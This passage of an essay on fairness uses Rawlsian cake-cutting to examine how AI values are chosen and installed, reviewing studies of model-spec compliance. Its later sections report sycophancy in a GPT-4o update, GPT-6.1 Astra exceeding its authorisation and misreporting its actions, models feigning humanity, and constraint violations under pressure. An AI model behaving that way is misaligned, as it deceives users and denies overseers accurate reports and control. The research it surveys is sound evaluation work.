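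Yancy's best argument is that people can accept a division that isn't fair. If all three had grown up in a society that gave men twice as much pie as women, they might split the pie that way without quarreling, but the split would still be unfair. Yancy also sees a regress in Xannon's approach. If people disagree about the division, Xannon looks for a fair procedure. If they disagree about the procedure, he needs another one to choose between procedures, and someone will always reject the latest one. Yancy would settle on the equal division at the start.

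Xannon replies that fairness is not written "upon the stars or the mountains", so it has to be found in people's minds if it is anywhere. Xannon also asks whether the point of fairness is to let people agree on a division instead of fighting over it. Yancy can be right that each person should get a third and still have a fight with Zaire. Zaire, more cynically, says that if "fair" only means "equal", Yancy should say "equal" and drop the other word, which is just a way of getting more pie. He thinks whoever appoints the committee to define fairness has already won the food.

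Xannon's way of settling the dispute presupposes a view of fairness. Averaging the three proposals gives each person's opinion equal weight, just as Yancy would give each person an equal slice, so Zaire is right that it is not neutral. Xannon could answer that giving opinions equal weight doesn't presuppose equal slices. Zaire might accept an equal vote even though he rejects an equal slice, as people accept elections they lose, perhaps because he expects to win other disputes. The procedure would then have achieved something. But if Zaire refuses, as he does in the dialogue, Xannon has nothing further to offer him.

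Zaire has a stronger case than Yancy admits. The argument for thirds assumed no relevant difference between the three, and hunger is a relevant difference on Rawls's account of allocative justice. If Zaire's hunger counts double, the logarithmic formula gives him exactly the half he asks for. But he is the only judge of how hungry he is. His claim is a rival standard of fairness if he would give Yancy half the pie on a day when Yancy was the hungry one, and otherwise it is only a demand.

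### Claims, needs and heads

Readers of the dialogue proposed other versions that change the answer. In one, Zaire's wife baked the pie that morning and left it in the forest for him, with a label under the plate to prove it. Someone then has a prior claim to the pie, so this is no longer a case of allocative justice. Rawls would ask what the rules of property and cooperation entitled each person to, and Zaire might get the whole pie.

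Another reader asked whether it would be fair to give everyone on Earth an equal portion of insulin. Almost nobody would say so, because only people with diabetes need it. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk about algorithms that make decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome's 1990 theory to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If Zaire's claim is twice as strong as each of the others', he gets half. If all three claims are equal, everyone gets a third. On this view, equal division is a special case, and Zaire and Yancy really disagree about how strong a claim hunger gives, which they would still need some way to measure.

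The number of participants can also be in doubt. A reader suggested that Zaire might have brought a dog that deserves an equal share. With four participants, each gets a quarter, so Zaire and his dog together get half. The same reader asked why Zaire doesn't split himself in two, collect two quarters and merge again. People can't do that, but someone with two accounts can do the equivalent in an online poll by voting twice. "Equal shares" has no definite meaning until the parties agree on who is to share.

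Yudkowsky explained in a comment that he was addressing people who ask "Friendly to who?" about a Friendly AI, and who suspect that whoever builds the system simply gets to decide what "Friendly" means. Zaire makes the same accusation about the word "fair". Yancy can at least answer in one short sentence, and anyone can test the answer with a scale. It is much harder to say what the equivalent of equal slices would be for an AI's values.

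### What a standard has to do

For perfect procedural justice, Rawls asks only that people can define the standard beforehand and that the procedure is sure to meet it. But a standard is of little practical use unless the parties also accept it and can check the result against it afterwards. The equal division of a cake meets both of these further conditions.

People can agree on a standard without being able to check whether a result meets it. In a criminal trial, legislators define the offence in advance, and hardly anyone disputes that the court should convict the guilty and nobody else, but once the jury has given its verdict, nobody can check it the way the men can check their slices by weighing them. If the parties reject a standard, a procedure might still be sure to meet it, but the people who came off worse would have no reason of their own to accept the result.

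Four standards for an AI's values come up repeatedly in the debate, but none works as well as equal shares do for the cake.

| Standard | Can people define it beforehand? | Do the parties accept it? | Can they check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slices of cake | Yes | Yes, by Rawls's stipulation | Yes, with a scale |
| Moral truth | Only by picking one moral theory | No | No |
| Satisfying everyone's preferences | Only after settling whose preferences count, which kind, and on what scale | Some do | Only roughly |
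| Acceptability to all | Yes, in outline | Many do | Yes for actual acceptance, by asking; no for reasonable acceptance |
| Equal influence | Yes | Many do | They can check the process, but not the values |

**Moral truth** is as independent as a standard can be. If some values are correct whatever anyone believes, no company or majority can make the wrong ones right, and Yancy's society of unequal pie-eaters shows why people want a standard like that. But "whatever is morally right" does not tell anyone which values to choose, and when somebody proposes a specific answer, such as utilitarianism, others reject it. This problem came up in the comments on the pie dialogue, where Yudkowsky asked how political philosophers would build a superintelligence that could answer moral questions only if someone first gave it an exact specification of what to compute. Paul Gowder, a commenter who knew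 the philosophical literature, began by assuming that an answer existed in a form such a machine could reach, but Yudkowsky declined to assume that.

People may yet discover the moral truth, perhaps after long reflection and with the help of better AI. But they would then be relying on an AI's moral judgement to decide what an AI's moral values should be, with nothing to check it against. Rawls (1985), in *Justice As Fairness*, wrote that he would like to avoid "claims to universal truth" for his own theory. Earlier, in section 14 of *A Theory of Justice*, he had thought it too much to suppose that most moral problems have a reasonable solution.

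**Satisfying everyone's preferences** seems easier to measure, but Rawls points out in section 15 of his book that adding up satisfaction requires a numerical measure for each person and some way of matching one person's scale to another's. Suppose two people rate two possible rules for a chatbot. Ann gives the first rule 10 points and the second 6. Joe gives the first 3 and the second 6. The first rule wins by 13 points to 12. But if Joe has strong feelings and tends to use small numbers, and we double his scores to allow for that, the second rule wins by 18 to 16. Nothing in the scores shows whether we should double them. Because of this problem, Rawls prefers to compare people by their shares of "primary goods", such as rights, income and opportunities, which he thinks everyone needs whatever else they want.

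Rawls, though, thought the main question was whether anyone should maximise total satisfaction at all, rather than whether it could be measured. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, raises a similar doubt about AI. A population's strong support for a discriminatory policy does not make the policy just. Neuman treats preferences as evidence about what an AI should do, but not as the final standard. He writes that a company that trains a model to win the approval of a pool of raters has aligned it with that procedure, and "not necessarily with justice".

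**Acceptability to all** means that the right values are those that everyone affected could accept. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind applies a test of this kind to AI in courts, welfare offices and banks. He argues that the people who deploy such systems must be able to justify them to citizens with different moral beliefs, so a firm's private goals are not enough.

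The word "could" causes the difficulty. If the test is whether people do accept the values, anyone can check by asking them, but a single Zaire can veto every proposal, and the unequal pie-eaters would also pass. If the test is whether reasonable people would accept the values, somebody has to decide who is reasonable, and Zaire and Yancy will not agree on that either. The test is better at ruling values out than at picking them. A rule that an AI should favour one religion's followers would fail, but many different documents could pass, and the test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

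Equal influence avoids most of these problems. People can define it in advance, for example by saying that each participant's vote must have the same chance of changing the result. An auditor can check for missing ballots or double voting. People who know more or will be affected more may claim a larger say, but one person, one vote is a familiar idea that many people accept.

However, equal influence is a test of how people chose the values, not of the values themselves. Suppose 1,000 people vote by 600 to 400 that a chatbot should give medical advice freely, and another 1,000 vote by 600 to 400 that it should always refer people to a doctor. Both groups have met the standard but reached opposite results. Now suppose a company executive writes the first rule on his own, word for word. Like the thief who took the gamblers' 60 dollars, he skipped the fair procedure, so he has not met the standard,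 although his document is identical to one that did. Nobody can tell by reading a document whether the people who chose it had equal influence.

Choosing equal influence as the standard therefore moves the case towards pure procedural justice, where the result is right because people actually followed a fair procedure. Influence itself can be divided equally, like the cake, by giving everyone one vote, and an auditor can check the shares, so the distribution of influence can come close to perfect procedural justice. But this doesn't extend to the values the voters choose, because they still have no independent test of those values.

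Influence is harder to divide equally than votes, because people with equal votes can still have unequal influence over what the votes are about. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes pluralism of outcomes, where a system's answers reflect many views, from pluralism of procedure, where the people affected also have a say over categories, evidence and the way their judgements are combined. He discusses a project that trained an image generator to depict more inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and turned them into training targets by majority vote. Many of the comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer might mean that the images were equally good, that the participant could not tell, or that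 the question made no sense to them, and a majority vote over pairs does not distinguish these meanings.

### Fair processes in place of true principles

Gabriel made the best-known argument for this approach in 2020. He held that the main task for people thinking about AI's values is to find principles that others can endorse as fair despite their different moral beliefs, not to identify the true moral theory. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* describes him as treating the whole problem as a question of whether the procedure for choosing the principles is fair. His reason comes from Rawls's later work, which holds that people who reason carefully and in good faith still reach different views about how to live. So even someone who had found the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it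 on them.

Gabriel suggested three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people support for different reasons. His main example is human rights, which some people support because they think human life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have tended to reduce suffering. But the most widely shared rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, only forbid things. They give an AI system no guidance in the many cases where nobody's rights are at stake. Rights to goods like health care and education give more guidance but have less support.

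Agreement on words can also hide disagreement about their meaning. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review in which Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. The guidelines converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (not doing harm), responsibility and privacy. But interpretations of these principles differed between guidelines, just as Zaire and Yancy could both endorse fairness while disagreeing about what it requires.

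Gabriel next suggests hypothetical agreement behind a "veil of ignorance", which Rawls used to derive his two principles of justice. We imagine people who do not know their own moral beliefs or their place in society, and ask what rules they would choose for AI. Gabriel expects them to want AI to be safe and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would value human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

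The veil is hypothetical, so a theorist has to work out what people behind it would choose, and the answer depends on what the theorist assumes about them. If one policy gives nine people 10 units of benefit and a tenth person 1 unit, while another gives all ten people 8, someone who expects to be any of the ten with equal probability and wants the highest expected benefit will choose the first policy, which averages 9.1. Someone most concerned about ending up as the tenth person will choose the second. As Neuman notes, the economist John Harsanyi used the first kind of chooser to derive utilitarianism from much the same starting point that led Rawls to put the least advantaged first.

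Neuman wonders whether a large language model could serve as the chooser. It has no class, nationality or childhood, and it has learned from the writings of people with all kinds of identities. He calls this a possible "view from everywhere", but presents it as a hypothesis because a model's judgements also depend on which texts its developers selected, whom they hired to rate its answers, and what their company's policies were. This dependence is a serious problem when choosing an AI's values, because the developers would be consulting a chooser whose opinions they had already shaped.

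Gabriel's last suggestion is to combine people's actual views using social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn individual judgements into collective ones. An old problem in this field is that the result can depend on the order of the votes. Suppose three people rank what a chatbot should do when a user asks about a legal but dangerous hobby. Ann prefers helping to warning, and warning to refusing. Joe prefers warning to refusing, and refusing to helping. Mia prefers refusing to helping, and helping to warning. Two of the three prefer helping to warning, two prefer warning to refusing, and two prefer refusing to helping. If they vote on two options at a time and drop the loser, whichever option enters last will win, so whoever sets the order decides the result even though each person has one vote in each round.

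The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of modest conditions in every case. Gabriel therefore does not expect a perfect formula. He is more hopeful about democratic methods, such as discussion and voting, because people who have endorsed a set of principles have some reason to regard them as binding. Endorsed principles would have this advantage even over better-justified ones that nobody had chosen. Researchers have since tried such democratic methods on a small scale.

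Gabriel's later work with the philosopher Geoffrey Keeling centres on claims. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a seminar talk at the University of Oxford, Gabriel (2025) disputes two common answers to the question of what AI should be aligned with: human intentions, and the goal of being helpful, honest and harmless. He and Keeling find both incomplete because they give too little guidance for systems that several parties depend on in many different settings. An assistant that handles messages between a landlord and a tenant, for example, cannot simply be helpful, because what helps one may hurt the other. Gabriel and Keeling also think that both answers rest on the wrong kind of justification. In their view, developers owe a justification to the people their AI system's actions affect, many of whom never gave it an instruction, and AI should be aligned with whatever principles come out of fair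 processes.

In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest one form such a process might take. They comment on resource-rational contractualism, the idea that an AI should act on principles the affected parties would agree to, and should use shortcuts to estimate that agreement when working it out in full would take too long. They propose a modified version centred on impartial deliberation, which could help people identify principles for AI and guide the AI's own moral reasoning.

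The quarrel in the forest comes up again when we consider people's claims and not just their votes. Someone who will live under an AI system's decisions every day seems to have a stronger claim to shape them than someone who will never encounter it. If fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, as *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* holds, then equal influence is fair only when the claims are equal. Yancy would give everyone one vote, and Zaire would ask for two because he has more at stake. A vote can't settle this dispute, because they would first have to agree on how many votes each of them gets.

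### Can a procedure do without a standard?

A critic can object that people who defend fair procedures rely on unacknowledged judgements about outcomes. If a developer picked one person at random from the world's population and trained its AI on that person's values, everyone would have the same chance of being picked, so influence would be perfectly equal before the draw. Yet most people would prefer a vote, and many would prefer a vote after a public discussion. They would have no reason to if they cared only about equal influence. The natural explanation is that they expect discussion and voting to lead to better values, or at least to avoid terrible ones, which is a judgement about outcomes.

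Proceduralists, who defend fair procedures, reply that only one person's opinion counts after the draw, whereas every ballot counts in a vote, and in a discussion people also owe each other reasons. Someone can therefore prefer the vote out of respect for the participants, without any view about what they will decide. This respect explains much of the preference for voting, but probably not all of it. If voters reliably chose cruel values and the random draw reliably produced decent ones, few people would still defend the vote.

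Rawls's own example of a pure procedure, gambling, also supports the critic. Rawls counts a bet as fair only if its expected gain is zero. That condition refers to outcomes, since we can't work out the expected gain without listing what each player might win or lose and how likely each result is. The proceduralist can accept this and reply that the condition applies to the whole range of possible results before anybody plays, and gives nobody a reason to object to the result that occurs. A player who loses all his money in a fair game has no complaint, even though we looked at possible losses to find out whether the game was fair.

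Procedures also seem to need limits. Even Rawls, who wants to leave distributive shares to a pure procedure, calls the outcome just only when it falls "within a certain range". Gabriel thinks AI systems that shape people's basic opportunities should protect citizens' rights and promote "substantively fair outcomes", with special attention to the worst-off. He could therefore reject an AI that worked against a minority even if a fair public vote had produced it.

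A proceduralist might try to derive such limits from the procedure itself. People whom an AI system silences or intimidates can't take part in the next vote on its values, so a rule against silencing them protects the procedure and needs no separate theory of good outcomes. This argument works well for freedom of speech and equal treatment of voters, but less well for those who take no part in any vote. Suppose a majority wants an AI that will help people torment animals for fun. Every voter would be as free as before, so explaining what is wrong with the rule requires a claim about animals and suffering, which goes beyond fair voting. The same applies to people who have not yet been born.

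The proceduralist's best argument is that the critic's view is contested too. People turn to a fair procedure because they have no agreed list of acceptable outcomes, so a critic who wants to overrule the vote in the name of substantive justice is adding one more disputed opinion. The proceduralist also relies on a moral belief, that everyone affected counts equally. But that belief assumes much less than a complete theory of the good, and people who disagree about religion, diet and politics can often share it.

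Much of the dispute is about how many outcomes people should rule out in advance. Both sides could accept a mixed arrangement in which agreed limits, such as basic human rights, exclude certain values and a fair procedure chooses among the rest. The limits would be an independent standard, because anyone could compare the finished document with them. Within the limits, the case would be one of pure procedural justice, so a reader who disliked the result could only ask whether the participants had followed the procedure. People would still have to agree on the limits, and the more the limits covered, the more people would disagree about them.

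## How precisely must the divider cut, and how precisely can an AI's values be set?

After people agree on a standard, someone still has to cut the cake to meet it. Rawls assumes that the man selected "can divide the cake equally", but real dividers make errors, and how much an error matters depends on how many people are sharing.

### What an unsteady hand costs

Suppose Dan and Ben share a cake of size 1 that both value by weight. Dan cuts, aiming at the middle, and misses by e, so one piece has size 1/2 + |e| and the other 1/2 − |e|. Ben takes the larger piece. Whichever side Dan erred on, he gets |e| less than half and Ben gets |e| more.

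If Dan's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the middle with standard deviation σ, his average miss is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. With σ at 5 per cent of the cake, he loses about 4 per cent of the cake on average, so from a 400-gram cake he gets about 184 grams and Ben gets 216. About one cut in 22 misses by more than a tenth of the cake. Aiming anywhere other than the middle would only make Dan's average miss larger, so the choose-last rule still gives him every reason to try for equal pieces, even though he no longer produces them.

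Three people need two cuts, each with its own error. The pieces have sizes 1/3 + e₁, 1/3 + e₂ − e₁ and 1/3 − e₂, and Dan gets the smallest. If the errors are independent, the smallest piece falls short of a third by about 1.17σ on average. With four people and three cuts, the shortfall is about 1.43σ. The table assumes that σ is 5 per cent of the cake for every cut.

| People sharing | Equal share | Divider's average share | Loss as a proportion of his equal share |
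|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 46.0% | 8% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 18% |
| 4 | 25% | 17.9% | 29% |

In the group of three, Ben picks first and gains on average what Dan loses. Carl picks second and gets a third of the cake on average, but less than a third half the time. Dan's loss comes from his own imprecise cutting, so he has a reason to cut more carefully.

### Measuring and cutting

Dan may misjudge where the middle is, or his knife may slip. If the two errors are independent, their variances add. Standard deviations of 3 per cent for his judgment and 4 per cent for his cutting then give the 5 per cent used above.

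If Dan's knife slips and he can measure the pieces, he can move slivers from the bigger piece to the smaller until they match. If each repair removes nine-tenths of the remaining error, three repairs reduce a miss of 5 per cent to 0.005 per cent. But if he has misjudged the middle, he sees nothing to repair, and practice with the knife won't help. With a perfect hand and the same judgement, he would still lose 2.4 per cent on average to a chooser who can see the difference. If Ben can't see it, he picks at random and neither man loses on average, but one of them gets the bigger piece without either knowing.

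A scale solves this problem. *Rawls on procedures*, a University of Groningen teaching slide, illustrates a perfect procedure with people dividing a cake using a good scale "to weigh the pieces (and the crumbs)". Like the parent who weighed out four slices, they don't need Rawls's rule.

### When the procedure is no longer sure

Perfect procedural justice needs a procedure that is sure to give the fair result. If Dan's errors follow a bell curve, the chance that he cuts exactly equal pieces is zero, so he and Ben need to agree on a tolerance. Suppose they treat two slices of a 400-gram cake as equal if the weights differ by no more than 10 grams. Dan's cut can then be off by up to 5 grams, or 1.25 per cent of the cake. If his errors have a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the cake, he cuts within this tolerance about one time in five. If the standard deviation is 1 per cent, he does so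 nearly four times in five.

In both cases the procedure sometimes fails to meet the standard, so the division is imperfect procedural justice. Unlike a jury, though, the men can keep correcting their result until it meets the standard.

Fair-division theorists also work with tolerances. *Which Unbounded Protocol for Envy Free Cake Cutting is Better?* (2015) defines a "near-exact" division as one in which everybody thinks each of p pieces is within ε of 1/p of the cake, and the number of cuts depends on ε. *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting* (2017) deals with moving-knife procedures like the one Dubins and Spanier described. The point where the knife should stop can be an irrational number, so a mediator who can only exchange messages with the participants has to settle for an approximation. The known moving-knife procedures are robust, meaning that small errors along the way make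 the shares only slightly unfair. But a theorist could design one that gives people radically different shares if a certain step doesn't come out exactly, even if the error is tiny.

### From a written document to a model's behaviour

When people choose values for an AI system, turning those values into the system's behaviour corresponds to cutting the cake. Developers usually write the values down first, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. But a language model's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical parameters, and nobody knows how to write a rule such as "be honest" directly into them.

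Instead, developers use the document in training. They give the model many sample prompts, and people or other AI models score its answers against the document. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The document therefore affects the model only through the graders' reading of it and the prompts the developers thought to include. Training may also reward other things, such as users' approval, which can pull the model away from the written rules.

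The documents that set out an AI's values leave gaps. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for them in OpenAI's Model Spec and found some of its terms vague. For example, OpenAI wants its models to take an objective point of view, but when a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, two reasonable answers both failed to be neutral, one by stressing fairness to the poor and the other by stressing the market.

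Some rules conflict. For example, OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid giving dangerous help. If a request has both a legitimate research use and a harmful one, helping breaks the safety rule and refusing breaks the rule about good intentions.

The rules also don't cover some cases in enough detail. In one case, a user in danger wanted to build a weapon for self-defence. Every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others just refused. The graders passed all of these answers because the Model Spec gave them no basis for preferring the more helpful ones.

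### How closely models follow their developers' rules

Several groups have measured how closely models follow such documents. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and used a language model to generate 20 test prompts for each. They tested 16 models from six developers. Their main measure was deliberately undemanding, because each company's own model graded answers from that company's models, sometimes including its own, against the company's rules. Anthropic's models complied 81.6 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. These are not compliance rates for ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers. The comparison is also uneven, because Google's document was a set of rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot.

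Some of the failures came from flaws in the rules. In dangerous situations, OpenAI wanted its models to add a disclaimer and stick to generic advice. Several models explained how to perform CPR on someone who needed it, and the graders marked the answers as violations, although CPR would have prevented the harm.

Zhang and colleagues tested harder cases, generating more than 300,000 requests in which a model has to favour one value over another, such as one for a board presentation that describes savings as certain, with no caveats. Three AI graders judged by majority vote whether the answers of five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. All five models passed on 76.1 per cent of a random sample of the requests, but on only 17.9 per cent of those where the models differed most from one another. Models trained on the same document behaved differently where it was unclear or contradictory,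 as several dividers with the same instructions might.

OpenAI's own test uses everyday requests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o, released in 2024, complied with 72 per cent of the prompts and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking, which graded its own answers too, scored highest at 89 per cent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores do not weight prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur. Part of the improvement may also come from changes to the Model Spec since the older models were trained.

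Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, focused on hard constraints, which are rules with words like "must" or "may not". They tested each rule with four prompts, from a direct request to an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's hard constraints in 58 of 160 tests, or 36 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke Anthropic's in none of 88, and a Claude Sonnet model did so in 3 of 87. Part of this difference comes from the companies' documents, because the two Claude models broke OpenAI's hard constraints in about 19 per cent of tests. On a smaller set of the same tests, GPT-5.5, from April 2026, broke the rules in 31.7 per cent and GPT-4o in 41.5 per cent. Rhodes and Singer acknowledge that their method tends to drop the qualifications from a rule, which makes the violation rates too high.

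Developers also report tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes a trial of a more realistic check, which estimates how often unwanted behaviour occurs in a sample that resembles real user traffic. When OpenAI ran this kind of check on GPT-5.5, it found that some faults had become rarer, such as inventing the results of software tools, and others more common, such as pretending to be human. According to the commentary *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, OpenAI suspected that false alarms explained the increases and planned to investigate. The commentator replied that one has to assume the worst until OpenAI investigates.

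### A faulty scale

That dispute is about measurement, and it comes up in all of these studies. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, any two of the three graders agreed only 68 to 77 per cent of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. One grader flagged 48.1 per cent of 5,000 answers as problematic, while the other two flagged about 36 per cent. They disagreed mostly because they read the rules differently. For example, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. One grader passed the curriculum because nothing in it was false, and another failed it because it left out established science.

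Rhodes and Singer used a Claude model as their main grader, so they also had models from Google and OpenAI regrade some of the answers. A single model's compliance score could differ by as much as 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on the grader. The ranking of the models hardly changed. That ranking can help a company buy the most compliant model, but it doesn't show whether even the best one is compliant enough. The men dividing a cake only need to compare the slices, because two slices that balance are equal, whereas there is nothing equivalent to compare a model's behaviour with.

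A faulty grader also makes errors in a model's values harder to correct, because developers use AI graders in training as well as in testing. If the training grader and the test grader misapply a rule in the same way, the model will learn the error and still pass the test. Dan would have the same problem if he trimmed his slices using a faulty balance and then checked them on it.

### Two misses at OpenAI

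In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter users and agree with them. This went against the specification the company had already written. Ahmed and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals in training. The company was like a divider who knows the slices should be equal but cuts them unevenly.

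In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out complex tasks with less human help, fell short of its standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that after internal tests the company dropped its plan to launch the model in October. The model sometimes exceeded its authorisation without checking back, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the story. The public accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short.

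Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model did improve on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI has yet to establish why the model got worse at staying in scope. But the two aims do conflict, and an instruction to be persistent and respect limits does not settle how to balance them when the model meets an obstacle.

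### Why a fair vote needs an accurate cut too

Perfect procedural justice needs precision because the procedure must be sure to reach the right result, but pure procedural justice also needs it, because the result of a fair procedure must be carried out accurately. Rawls's gamblers could play a fair game and still end up with the wrong sums if the cashier made mistakes. Take again the group that voted for a chatbot that always refers people to a doctor. Suppose the developer trains it to do so, but it still gives its own medical advice in one conversation out of five. If fair voting makes the values right, the voters' rule is right, but nobody voted for the behaviour that users actually get.

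The vote may have had no independent standard to meet, but its result is an independent standard for the training, because the voters defined it before the training began and anyone can compare the chatbot's behaviour with it. Installing the values is therefore a case of perfect or imperfect procedural justice, however people chose them. At present it is imperfect, because no known training method is sure to make a model behave as a document specifies. If people chose the values by an imperfect procedure, the errors of training add to the errors of that choice.

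In the CPR answers, the models arguably did what people wanted from the rule, and the wording was at fault, so those answers are weak evidence that a miss can be an improvement. It is harder to judge a model that comes out of training more cautious or more generous than anyone who chose its values intended. Someone who believes in moral truth could welcome a change for the better, but could not rely on the next one. Someone who believes in equal influence should object even to a lucky change, because it came from a grader's reading or a choice of sample prompts, and the participants had no say in either. The more the wording leaves open, the more it leaves to whoever writes the graders' instructions.

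### How much error people can accept

Moving the knife slightly changes the value of a slice only slightly, and most people wouldn't complain about a few grams of cake. If Dan and Ben take turns cutting and are equally clumsy, their losses also even out over the years. But whether a model had permission to use a tool is often a yes-or-no matter, so a small misreading can turn an authorised action into an unauthorised one, as in the fair-division procedure where one inexact step changes everyone's shares. A model's errors also don't even out, because the same model answers everyone and repeats the same mistakes.

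How much error is acceptable also depends on the rule. In one of Guo and Wolfe's prompts, a developer has told the chatbot to reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Writing all three counts as much in the overall score as any other failure, though few people would mind it much. Rhodes and Singer give a "must" rule more than three times the weight of a "should" rule, which is crude but closer to what people care about. Some rules are also broad on purpose. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a mixture of background values and explicit rules, and a value such as kindness allows many answers. For such values, a model only has to stay within the range that people meant to allow.

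For the strictest rules, the tolerance may be so small that testing cannot confirm it. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Claude Haiku's clean record in 88 tests is compatible with a failure rate of around 3 per cent, and even a perfect score on OpenAI's 596 prompts would be compatible with a rate of half a per cent. To show that a model breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 conversations, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, all resembling the conversations the model will have in use. At a million conversations a day, that rate would still allow up to 100 violations daily, which people might accept if the model were writing unwanted haikus, but probably not if agents were using tools without authorisation.

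## What if the participants want something other than the largest piece?

Rawls's divider cuts the cake equally because he wants the largest piece he can get and expects the choosers to want the same for themselves. If one person has a different motive, the others may have reason to act differently too, even if the divider can cut accurately.

### Manners, grudges and accomplices

Suppose Dan cuts a cake for himself and Ben, whose parents taught him to leave the larger slice for others. Dan thinks Ben will take the smaller slice with probability p. If the larger slice is a fraction x of the cake, Dan can expect px + (1 − p)(1 − x) of the cake. When p is above a half, this grows with x, so Dan should cut as unequally as he can. Ben's manners probably have limits, though. Suppose the chance that he takes the smaller slice falls linearly from 100 per cent when the slices are almost equal to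 zero when one slice is the whole cake. Dan can then expect the most cake, about 56 per cent, by cutting slices of 62.5 and 37.5 per cent.

If Ben takes the smaller piece because he isn't hungry, he gets what he wants and has no complaint. If he is hungry and takes it only to be polite, he gets less cake because of his manners. Dan is no greedier than before, but his greed gives him a reason to cut the cake evenly only if he expects Ben to take the larger piece.

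Dan can care about how much cake the others get and still have reason to cut equally. Suppose he values each gram that somebody else eats as much as w grams of his own. If he gets a piece of size s, the others share 1 − s, and his satisfaction is s + w(1 − s), or w + (1 − w)s. As long as w is below 1, he wants s to be as large as possible, so he cuts equally. This holds whether he is fond of his guests or resents every bite they take, in which case w is negative. He has a reason to leave himself a small piece only if w is above 1, meaning that he cares more about other people's cake than his own.

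A resentful divider may prefer to destroy the cake if he can, for example by dropping it on the floor. Suppose each gram that someone else gets annoys him c times as much as a gram of his own pleases him. Everyone else's slice is at least as large as his, so with n people and a slice of s grams for himself, his satisfaction is at most s(1 − c(n − 1)). That is negative if c is above 1/(n − 1). With four people, a man who minds the others' grams half as much as he enjoys his own would rather ruin the whole cake, leaving all four with nothing.

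With three people, the divider can also collude with one of the choosers. Suppose Dan, the divider, agrees in advance with Ben, who picks first, to pool their slices. Dan cuts the cake 98/1/1, Ben takes the 98 per cent, and Carl has to take 1 per cent. Dan and Ben end up with 49.5 per cent each instead of a third. Everybody here wants as much cake as possible and both choosers take the largest piece on offer, so an equal division also depends on the participants not making deals.

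Once Ben has 98 per cent of the cake, greed gives him a reason to keep it, so Dan has to trust him or have some hold over him, perhaps because they will share other cakes later. The plot also depends on Ben picking before Carl. If Ben and Carl draw lots for the order after Dan has cut, Carl picks first half the time and takes the 98 per cent himself. Dan and Ben can then expect only 50.5 per cent between them, less than the two-thirds they would have had from an equal cut. Whatever the slices, Carl's average share is half the sum of the two largest, which is never below a third. He may still end up with 1 per cent, however, whereas last diminisher would still guarantee him a third.

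### Dividers in the laboratory

Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2022), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, tested how people behave when they do the cutting. They knew of no earlier laboratory experiment with a divisible good whose parts differ in value. In July 2018 they recruited 136 people at the University of Essex, mostly undergraduates, but lost the data of three to technical faults.

The cake was a line on a computer screen. Green stretches marked the parts the participant valued, and the whole line was worth 120 points. Participants divided each cake seven times against the same opponents with the same tastes, and after every round they saw what each piece was worth to them. Before the last two rounds, the experimenters showed them the opponents' tastes. The opponents were computer programs that always acted truthfully on those tastes, though the participants did not know this.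 Each participant received £5 for coming, plus £1 for every ten points earned in two randomly chosen rounds.

In cut-and-choose, every participant played the divider. The instructions suggested cutting the line into two pieces worth 60 points each, which guaranteed 60, and explained that any other cut might earn more or less. Dividers averaged 68 points in the first round, 82 in the fifth and 89 in the last, when they could see the opponent's tastes.

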